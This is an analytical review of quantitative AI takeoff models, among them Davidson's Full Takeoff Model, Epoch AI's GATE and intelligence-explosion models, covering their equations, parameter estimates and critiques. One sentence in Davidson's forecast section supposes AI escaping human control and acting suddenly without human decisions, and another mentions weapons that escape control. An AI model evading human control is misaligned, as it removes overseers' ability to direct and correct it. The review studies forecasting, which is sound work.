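In the median run, AI could do all cognitive tasks by 2043. Davidson compares this with 2053 for Bio Anchors. He uses the same distribution of compute requirements, except for the tenfold increase for AGI and a 4% instead of 10% chance that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. The model gives an 89% chance of full automation before 2100.

Most of the difference from Bio Anchors comes from AI speeding up research and economic growth before it can do everything. Davidson estimates that this is worth about six years, and faster growth in training budgets about two more. Some slower assumptions elsewhere partly offset them. The more compute AGI needs, the larger the difference:

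| Compute requirement for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The best-guess run on the website reaches full automation around 2040, about four years earlier than the 2044 in the table. It is earlier because it includes a feature, left out of the table, that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each task once the AI is trained. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. On Davidson's best guesses, by the time anyone could train AGI there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of it. Developers could use some of that compute to get the same work from a weaker model, years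 earlier. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including the feature brings full automation forward by about five years. The reviewer, who saw a draft with the feature switched off, argued that it should be on because the results were so sensitive to it.

The website also gives two different sets of medians. Its description of the model gives 2045 and 3.6 years, while its table of results gives 2043.3 and 2.9, the same as Davidson's report. The most likely explanation is that the description refers to a different version, since Epoch AI was still developing the model. The code repository, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, treats Davidson's conservative and aggressive inputs as the 5th and 95th percentiles of each range, whereas his report treats them as the ends of the range, and this alone could change the medians. The two-year difference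 is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, which gives a 10% chance of full automation by 2029 and a 20% chance that it comes after 2070.

### Easier AGI means a faster takeoff

Davidson tested each input by moving it from its conservative value to its aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, and these two inputs also have the least direct evidence behind them. The next four were the penalty for parallel research, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and how badly the remaining human tasks hold up research. The scope for replacing training with thinking time came seventh.

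If AGI takes less compute, it comes sooner, and takeoff is also likely to be faster, because there is less room for a wide gap between existing AI and AGI and because more of the world's chips are still available for the largest training run. Davidson estimated that in 2022 a single run could grow by three or four orders of magnitude just by using a larger share of existing chips, and he expected this to fall to one or two by 2030. A company that bought most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year might train a model a hundred times larger than any before it. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, that purchase could take AI from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them.

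Oddly, building bigger models early could make takeoff slower by leaving less room for a sudden jump later. Davidson doesn't recommend this. It could also set off the rush of investment sooner and leave less time for safety research.

He reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Daniel Kokotajlo, who preferred a requirement of 3 × 10^29, also suggested doubling the returns to software research to 2.5.

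The model's median date for wake-up, the surge in AI investment, was late 2036, but the surge began more than a decade earlier. Researchers recalculated the forecast in 2025 with newer data.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is the good training data and realistic practice environments that AI developers need. If these take a long time to produce, takeoff will be slower than the model predicts. Automation could speed up their production too, but the supply of good data wasn't already doubling every year or two, as effective compute was.

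The model also assumes that companies use AI as soon as it can do a task profitably, and that the people it replaces move to other tasks at once. Delays would postpone AI's contribution to research and therefore AGI. Davidson expects them to be short in AI research and chipmaking, where there are fewer regulations and no customers wary of AI. He admits that assuming no delays makes the GDP forecasts too high. Two years before full automation, world output in the median results is doubling every 2.4 years, and a year later it is doubling every eight months.

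The reviewer wanted the equations to include these delays. Davidson had allowed for them partly by choosing a narrower gap, reasoning that companies will do little with AI until it can take over whole jobs. A narrower gap and a delay can both shorten takeoff, but they produce different paths. For example, if companies always need at least a few months to put a new system to work, progress can't keep accelerating without limit, however good the software gets.

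New kinds of algorithm are harder to add to the model. It assumes that better software multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same amount, whatever the size of the training run. The reviewer pointed out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gained more from extra compute than the older LSTM design. Extrapolating that pattern from 10^24 FLOP to 10^36 makes the transformer's advantage about 150 times larger than a fixed multiplier would suggest. Three more advances of the same kind would make the model wrong by a factor of several million. This is a long extrapolation from a single comparison, but it shows how a model fitted to past progress could badly underestimate a change of method.

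The reviewer thought a change of that sort, perhaps a new way of getting models to reason step by step, might bring AGI within the decade. If it didn't, and a model like Davidson's was right, the reviewer thought takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap might be wider. The reviewer also asked for a test of the whole model, such as starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress.

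The model also simplifies investment, which grows at one set of rates before wake-up and another afterwards, without representing investors' decisions about whether a larger training run would be profitable. Davidson has called this a significant weakness.

### How harder tasks bring investment forward

The most detailed published criticism of the model starts from a few lines of its code. Davidson chose how much compute AI needs to perform 20% of tasks and 100% of tasks, and the code calculates the requirements for other percentages. It divides the gap between Davidson's two values into seven equal multiplicative steps, then places the 10% and 5% requirements one and a half and two and a half steps below the 20% requirement. Widening the gap therefore also moves the 10% and 5% requirements further below the 20% requirement.

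The result is strange. Suppose someone decides that the last and hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the requirement for 20% of tasks. The easiest tasks then become easier:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Best guess (FLOP) | Hardest tasks need 1,000 times more (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
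| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Because wake-up happens at 6%, the investment boom now starts about two and a half years earlier. There is no real-world reason why a harder final stage of automation should make investors excited sooner.

The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements for the first 20% of tasks no longer depended on the size of the gap. Making the final tasks harder then did not change the date of wake-up, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. The critic also tried the opposite case, in which a clever trick lets AI go almost directly from 20% of tasks to all of them. In the original code, this delayed wake-up by three years, which offset most of the benefit, so AGI came only a little over a year sooner. In the revised code, it came 3.4 years sooner.

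Davidson answered that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, they probably lie close together below it too. That is a reasonable general tendency, but it doesn't justify a fixed ratio. It also fits poorly with his own view that getting from about 1% of tasks to 20% will take at least roughly as much additional compute, in orders of magnitude, as getting from 20% to 100%. His best-guess inputs imply only about half as much.

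Another criticism is of one of the report's main lessons, that if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. In Davidson's own experiments, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. The critic replied that this holds only if nothing else changes along with the gap, and that in practice, whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI to substitute for people in research. Widening the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowering ρ in research to −1.25 and switching off the trade-off between training and thinking time gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI. The critic is right, because the lesson describes what happens when only one input changes, and showing that the real causes are independent would take a separate argument.

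The critic also objected to the fixed list of tasks. Automating everything people did in 2020 would not automate the whole economy if people had since found new work that AI couldn't do. Davidson had suggested lowering ρ and counting any new tasks in the compute requirement for AGI. But then the requirement depends on when AGI arrives, which the model is supposed to forecast.

The flaw in the code shifts the model's dates by two or three years, while changing the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude shifts them by ten years. The broader complaint about hidden assumptions is more serious, because a user who changes the inputs on the website can't easily tell which conclusions come from those inputs and which come from the equations.

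### Davidson's own forecast

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because a sudden jump in capability could carry AI across even a wide gap. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human level, worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for collecting data, deploying AI and moving people to new work.

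| Percentile | Simulation (years) | Simulation with lower compute requirements (years) | Davidson's judgement (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

His adjustments barely move the median, but they make both very short and very long takeoffs more likely. He described his probabilities as still "massively in flux".

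All these figures concern what AI could do within a year of organisations making it a priority. If AI remains under human control, Davidson expects actual use to spread more slowly, taking about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. AI that escaped human control could have most of its impact very suddenly, because human decisions about where to use it would no longer slow it down.

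## GATE: adding investment decisions to the automation model

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on AI compute follows a fixed rule, whether or not a bigger training run would pay for itself. In Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), released in March 2025, an imaginary planner instead decides each year how to divide the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, AI research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to make people as well off as possible over the whole future.

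### From money to effective compute

GATE measures effective compute as C = Q · S. Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. The planner can raise C by buying chips, by paying for research into cheaper chips, or by paying for better software. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while a better chip design affects only chips bought afterwards. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub wrote that he considered this distinction critical and knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

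Research follows the usual law, with money (I) in place of researchers and an added ceiling:

growth rate of S = θ · (I^λ / S^β) · (1 − log S / log S_max)

The constant θ matches the formula to today's rate of progress. The last bracket slows progress as software approaches its maximum efficiency, S_max. When software is halfway there in orders of magnitude, the bracket halves the pace. Nobody knows the value of S_max. The technical paper, *GATE*, puts it at 10,000 times today's efficiency in a table but 100,000 times in the text.

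Epoch AI also assumes that money buys research inefficiently. With the values in the paper's text (λ = 0.14, β = 0.32), spending that grows by 10% a year sustains software growth of only about 4.4% a year, even before the ceiling slows it.

Chips wear out at 30% a year, and buying many at once is expensive because factories take about two years to build. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the cost of one year's purchases is

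cost = (Q / 8H) · [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1]

where H is the computation per year that a dollar's worth of chips provides, and x is the amount of new computing capacity as a fraction of the existing stock. The penalty rises steeply:

| New capacity in one year, relative to existing stock | Cost relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

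Adding ordinary capital equal to the whole existing stock in a year would cost only one and a half times the normal price.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, starts at 10% and stays there until training runs reach a threshold. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

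X is the effective size of the largest training run, X₀ is the threshold, and X₁ is the size at which AI can do everything, including physical work. By default, X₀ is about 4 × 10^30 FLOP and X₁ about 3 × 10^36, so each order of magnitude between them automates another 15% of tasks.

The figure for X₁ comes from Bio Anchors, but Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute in terms of 2025 algorithms. If algorithmic progress halved compute requirements every eight months between those years, the rate that one study cited by Epoch AI found for language models, GATE's requirement is about two orders of magnitude stricter than Cotra's.

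X is larger than the training run because GATE, like the Full Takeoff Model, lets developers substitute computation at run time for training. Epoch AI assumes that up to 100,000 times more run-time computation can make up for a training run about 300 times smaller. Automation therefore starts to rise once developers train a model with about 10^28 effective FLOP, only about 230 times the largest run at the start of the simulation. But if a task calls for ten times more training than the model has had, doing it takes a hundred times more run-time computation.

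GATE uses compute that isn't used for training to run AI workers. The number of AI workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. That requirement rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on software that reads printed characters, and the upper figure is somewhat more than its estimate for a human brain.

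Golub wanted a clearer justification for the trade-off between training and running costs. In GATE, a larger training run makes hard tasks cheaper to perform, whereas the largest commercial models usually cost the most per word. Both can be true if a better model needs far fewer words to solve a problem, but the paper doesn't show that it does.

### From automated tasks to growth

Output depends on total labour, N, and ordinary capital, K:

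Y = A · N^0.65 · K^0.35

Like the economists' task-based models, GATE combines human and AI work on all tasks with a CES function. It sets ρ to −0.65. The default model has no fixed resource such as land, but users can add one.

A simplified calculation shows how this can produce very fast growth well before full automation. Suppose the share of tasks done by AI rises from 10% to 30%, AI workers are unlimited on those tasks, and the people they replace move to the remaining ones. Output rises by 51% even with no new capital, or 23% a year if the rise is spread over two years. With ρ at −2.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by 26%, or about 12% a year.

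GATE holds the general level of technology, A, constant, so AI never invents anything outside chips and AI software. Epoch AI left such inventions out partly because they tend to produce the kind of growth that reaches infinity in Roodman's model, and a planner can't sensibly compare futures with unlimited consumption.

### How the planner chooses

The planner maximises

∫ e^(−(δ−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

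where c is consumption per person, n is population growth and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. The parameter η, set at 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each year's consumption and investment together can't exceed that year's output. A computer searches for the best plan by starting from a guess and improving it repeatedly, with five decisions for each of 160 years.

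Because automation will make people much richer, the planner has a reason to let them consume more now and invest less. If consumption per person is about to grow by 20% a year, for example, an investment has to return about 34% a year (5% + 1.45 × 20%) to be worthwhile. But the returns to AI investment are enormous. Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would turn much of that into income from AI. Even a short delay would therefore be very costly.

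The second force is much stronger. In the default run, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The post that launched *GATE* gave a slightly lower figure, 20% of output or nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic. The planner spends most of this money before AI produces much of value, because it must build chip factories and data centres before it can train and run the AI systems that will repay the investment. It diverts resources from ordinary capital to build them.

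If spending started at $200 billion and grew 22% a year, as Davidson's rule assumes, it would take more than twenty years to reach $25 trillion. Unlike Davidson's investors, who respond to what AI can already do, GATE's planner responds to what it will be able to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, another of Epoch AI's reviewers, also thought GATE represented how earnings from automation pay for new chip factories better than earlier takeoff models did.

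### Default results and frictions

In the default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discussing the model on their podcast (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, 2025), said its default settings produce full automation in 2035 or 2040. Epoch AI says only that, even under cautious assumptions, the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

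Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model less aggressive:

- A "research wedge" makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as a company might if competitors could copy its discoveries.
- Uncertainty makes the planner allow for the possibility that automation will stop early, for example at 30% of tasks. The planner finds out only by passing that point.
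- A ban on changing tasks means that people whose work AI takes over never move to other work.

The wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, perhaps because it applies to research but not to buying chips. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% cuts initial AI investment from 24% of output to about 15%. With all three additions, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

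In the simplified calculation above, if the ban on changing tasks means displaced people never find other work, going from 10% to 30% automation over two years raises output by 29%, or about 13% a year, instead of 51%. This assumption is deliberately extreme, since some of those people would find new jobs, but over only two years it may be more realistic than the default, in which everyone moves at once.

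Changing the other inputs doesn't remove the acceleration either. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that such a model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. Epoch AI ruled that out by assuming that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and better algorithms.

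### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

Actual investment has been far below the default path. Epoch AI estimated that the major AI companies were spending about $200 billion a year in 2024, less than a hundredth of what the planner spends in 2025. Spending the entire $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project in 2025 would have reached only 2% of the planner's figure for that year. Spending has risen quickly since, but a trillion dollars in 2026 would still be only 4% of the planner's 2025 figure.

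The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, roughly its usual rate. In 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reported that AI had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, but that its economic effects remained "muted".

These two misses count as one, because the growth surge in 2027 depends on the huge investment that comes before it. The comparison therefore shows that the planner is a poor guide to how the world funds AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the automation curve is right, because a slower investment path could lead to the same automation years later.

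Potlogea and Ho can't say which missing factor explains the gap. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will become cheap, or follow other investors. They also take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. That inference is weak because the planner knows by default that enough compute will automate everything, and real investors don't. The $25 trillion is better read as an estimate of what AI investment would be worth to someone who was certain of that.

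### The economists' objections

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper didn't change their minds. Benzell's main reason was that such growth requires average output to rise across the whole economy, including mining by hand and low-paid cleaning work. He guessed that people could do about a quarter of all work remotely. Even if AI took over all of that by 2027, there would be no time to build the machines for the rest of the work.

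He also wanted Epoch AI to drop the planner and let users set the saving rate. Full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers, and governments can change total saving by running deficits. A single household that represents the whole world captures none of this. His change would remove GATE's main innovation, but it would probably make the model better for forecasting, given how far the planner's first decision was from reality.

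Competition between AI companies could push investment in either direction. Fradkin expects them to invest too little overall, because they can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Benzell worries more about waste, since five leading laboratories may each pay to train a similar model. He would divide the training compute by five, but accepts that this might delay automation by only a year when compute grows by orders of magnitude.

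Both economists, like Golub, questioned the fixed ρ. GATE uses the same value for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as hard to substitute for each other as any two steps in surgery. Benzell recommended a much lower value than the average pair of tasks would suggest, because the few tasks that nothing can replace hold back output. Golub was concerned that ρ will change over time. AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable at first, but a later version might supervise or replace that professional. He thought many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed in this way.

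Benzell's criticism that the 10% starting level of automation had no basis was less fair, because the paper gives two reasons for it. It is the level at which the model reproduces the share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s, and it roughly matches a published estimate of how much automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017.

Golub also questioned whether the world does too little AI research. Companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries, but they don't bear all the risks either, including political instability and weapons that escape human control. If those risks outweigh the uncaptured benefits, slower development could be better for everyone. The model leaves out such risks, so its planner has no reason to slow down on their account.

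### Regulation and the end of automation

GATE doesn't include laws that reserve jobs such as judging for people, or customers who refuse to deal with a machine. The paper suggests that researchers could add a cap on training runs or a tax on chips to the model. Those policies would slow AI development, but they wouldn't represent laws that bar AI from jobs it can do. Benzell wanted a setting for such laws and another for government spending, because a takeoff could raise both tax revenue and the interest on public debt.

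Potlogea and Ho reply to the sceptics that other critics find GATE far too cautious. Its general technology never improves, and AI software can't improve itself explosively unless the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year. They also worry that adding one bottleneck after another would amount to forcing a more comfortable answer. They conclude that nobody should be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen this century. That is reasonable, although the model's errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out.

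In its guide to the website, Epoch AI says that the outputs are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The search for the best plan can also fail, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and check whether the result persists.

Epoch AI expects GATE to be especially unreliable near and after full automation. In the model, training mainly extends the range of human tasks that AI can do. Once AI can do all of them, the planner stops training new models, even though more capable AI might do valuable work that no person can.

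## Models of AI research automating itself

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists who have since modeled his idea mathematically find that an explosion may or may not follow. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE include this feedback loop along with the rest of the economy. Other models study it on its own, usually with a fixed stock of chips, so all progress has to come from software.

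### The condition for acceleration

With a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research on its own software, the growth rate in the research law therefore becomes, apart from a constant:

Ṡ/S = S^(λ−β)

Modellers usually state the condition for acceleration, that λ is larger than β, as a ratio: r = λ/β has to be above 1.

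Roodman fitted the same equation to world output, with B in place of λ−β. If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before (2^−0.2). If the first doubling takes a year, any number of doublings will fit within about 7.7 years. If λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress continues but slows.

As in the Full Takeoff Model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, explains why the threshold is 1. In a system where 200 units of input produce 20 units of output and a tenth of the output is reinvested, inputs grow by 1%. If doubling the inputs to 400 only doubles output to 40, inputs still grow by 1%. If output instead rises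 to 80, an r of 2, inputs grow by 2% and the next doubling comes sooner.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. With λ at 0.24 and β at 0.2, r is also 1.2, but the reduction is under 3%. In either case the acceleration eventually ends, because r falls as software approaches physical limits.

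### Estimates of r

Tadepalli and Forethought have collected estimates of r for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for chess and computer vision include values above and below 1. Forethought adjusts such figures upwards because better software gives AI new abilities as well as making existing ones more efficient, and downwards because experiments need scarce compute. It concludes that r for AI software is around 1 and possibly slightly higher. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had argued from similar evidence that automated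 research could overcome diminishing returns.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They describe the evidence for their result as limited and the modelling as stylised.

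### More researchers or better ones

Using a single r assumes that quantity and quality are interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI has already mastered, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

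If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything back, as in the economists' models of automation. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Acceleration therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1−σ) × growth of research effort]

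where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The lower σ is, the faster the human-only share has to shrink.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, both as continuous rates, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit, measures this by testing AI models. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

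The capability figure is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests, because it depends on 96 tasks that METR chose for testing AI. Those tasks may not resemble a researcher's usual work, and the figure also assumes that the pattern continues for much longer tasks. Even so, efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of Tadepalli's random draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%.

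### How much progress would fit into a year

A model that predicts accelerating progress can still predict only modest change if the acceleration starts slowly or soon reaches a limit. Davidson and Thomas Houlden addressed this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), using three uncertain inputs: how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, the value of r after that, and how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of efficiency. Their central value for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress slows down after the initial jump in many of their simulations.

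A simplified example shows how the inputs interact. Suppose software efficiency was doubling every eight months, automation makes progress eight times faster at first, and software can double ten more times, which is about a thousandfold improvement. Without automation, the ten doublings would take nearly seven years. With it, they take:

| λ−β | r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 1 | 6 months |
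| 0 | 1 | 10 months |
| −0.2 | below 1 | 20 months |

Even when r is below 1, the initial speed-up compresses almost seven years of software progress into less than two. If that speed-up is large, whether r exceeds 1 therefore matters less for the next few years than it might seem. If automation only doubled the pace at first, all three times would be four times as long.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. The estimate does not cover when AI will reach that point.

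Long training runs could also slow the process, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues note that these runs can take three months or more, and a new generation of AI can't start improving the next one until its own training is finished. Developers might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

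AI could also improve the chips it runs on and help manufacture more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, separate these possibilities into three feedback loops, and Forethought gives rough odds that each would be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself:

| Loop | What AI does | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | writes better algorithms and produces better training data | around 1 | 50% |
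| Chip technology | designs better chips | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | builds more chips, with the help of robots | above 1 | 80% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from the r of about 5 in Davidson's earlier work. Thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research, which reduces r to 3. Better chips can train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it, and Forethought guesses that this doubles r to 6. It then lowers r to 4 because chip research keeps getting harder. The odds are only 65% despite the high r, partly because some experts think current chip designs are close to fundamental limits.

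In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots' design raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has usually made up for scarcity.

When loops operate together, their r values add. Forethought therefore gives a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology combined, and 90% from all three loops. These estimates don't account for regulation or a deliberate slowdown. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start, because building a chip factory takes years, while a developer can use better software almost immediately.

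### A network of research sectors

The loops would run at the same time as automation in the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI workers, which can then improve software. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

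A stripped-down version of the model makes the condition concrete. Suppose AI does the same share f of the tasks in every sector, the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips. The effective number of AI workers then grows with software efficiency, chip technology and output. Each sector's research effort grows f times as fast as that number, apart from the contribution of human population growth. Adding up the effects gives the condition for explosive growth:

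f × (r_software + r_chips + r_general/w + 1) > 1

Here r_general is the return to research in the rest of the economy and w is labour's share of income before automation. The final 1 represents AI workers producing goods that pay for more AI workers. With returns of 1.2 for software, 5.2 for chips and 0.32 for the rest of the economy, and a labour share of 0.65, the bracket equals 7.9, and growth explodes once AI does about 13% of tasks.

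The full calibration also gives 13%, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four researchers. Automating 8% of tasks is already enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. In their calibration, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. The difference is only about fivefold in the simplified formula, so it isn't a substitute for the full model.

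In the formula, small amounts of automation elsewhere can also help the software loop. If AI does all software research but only 5% of other tasks, the software term counts in full, and the other terms, counted at a twentieth of their value, add about 0.33. Growth can then explode even if r for software is only 0.7. In the paper's simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

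The main weakness of both results is the Cobb-Douglas function, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that humans still do. With such bottlenecks, passing 13% once would not be enough for growth to explode. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to when growth would visibly change.

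Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on the network model to study AI that still works alongside human researchers. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1.

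Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discoveries by 0.5%. It also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discoveries by another 0.5%. The total increase is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9%, which is below 1%, so the acceleration fades. If each 1% of capability raised the rate by 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.06% and the acceleration would sustain itself.

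They use an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI and find that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%, and it appears to be rising. They add that AI might get much better at AI research without improving as quickly at the broader work that matters to the economy.

### Whether experiments stop the loop

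The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that even a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers has only so many chips on which to test their ideas. If researchers can't replace experiments with better thinking, progress will slow as soon as useful tests occupy all the chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows how the condition for an explosion changes with σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the compute they use for experiments:

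| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 (easy) | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | r × researchers' exponent above 1 |
| σ below 1 (hard) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

When substitution is hard, an explosion is very unlikely. It would require ideas to get easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

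A software intelligence explosion is also hard to reach in the Cobb-Douglas case. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses continuous growth rates of 1.1 a year for algorithms, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for research compute. Dividing progress by the growth in researchers alone gives an r of about 1.3. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew at about 1.15 a year, and r is slightly below 1. Only the researchers' third of that effort would then grow automatically with better software, which reduces the effective return to roughly 0.3. Other estimates may therefore credit researchers with some progress that came from growth in compute.

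Epoch AI argued that researchers and compute are hard to substitute for each other, using an estimate of σ = 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on researchers and compute, the CES function limits software progress to 2^(−1/ρ) times its current pace, however many AI researchers there are. That limit is about six times the current pace at a ρ of −0.4, 32 times at −0.2, and 1,024 times at −0.1.

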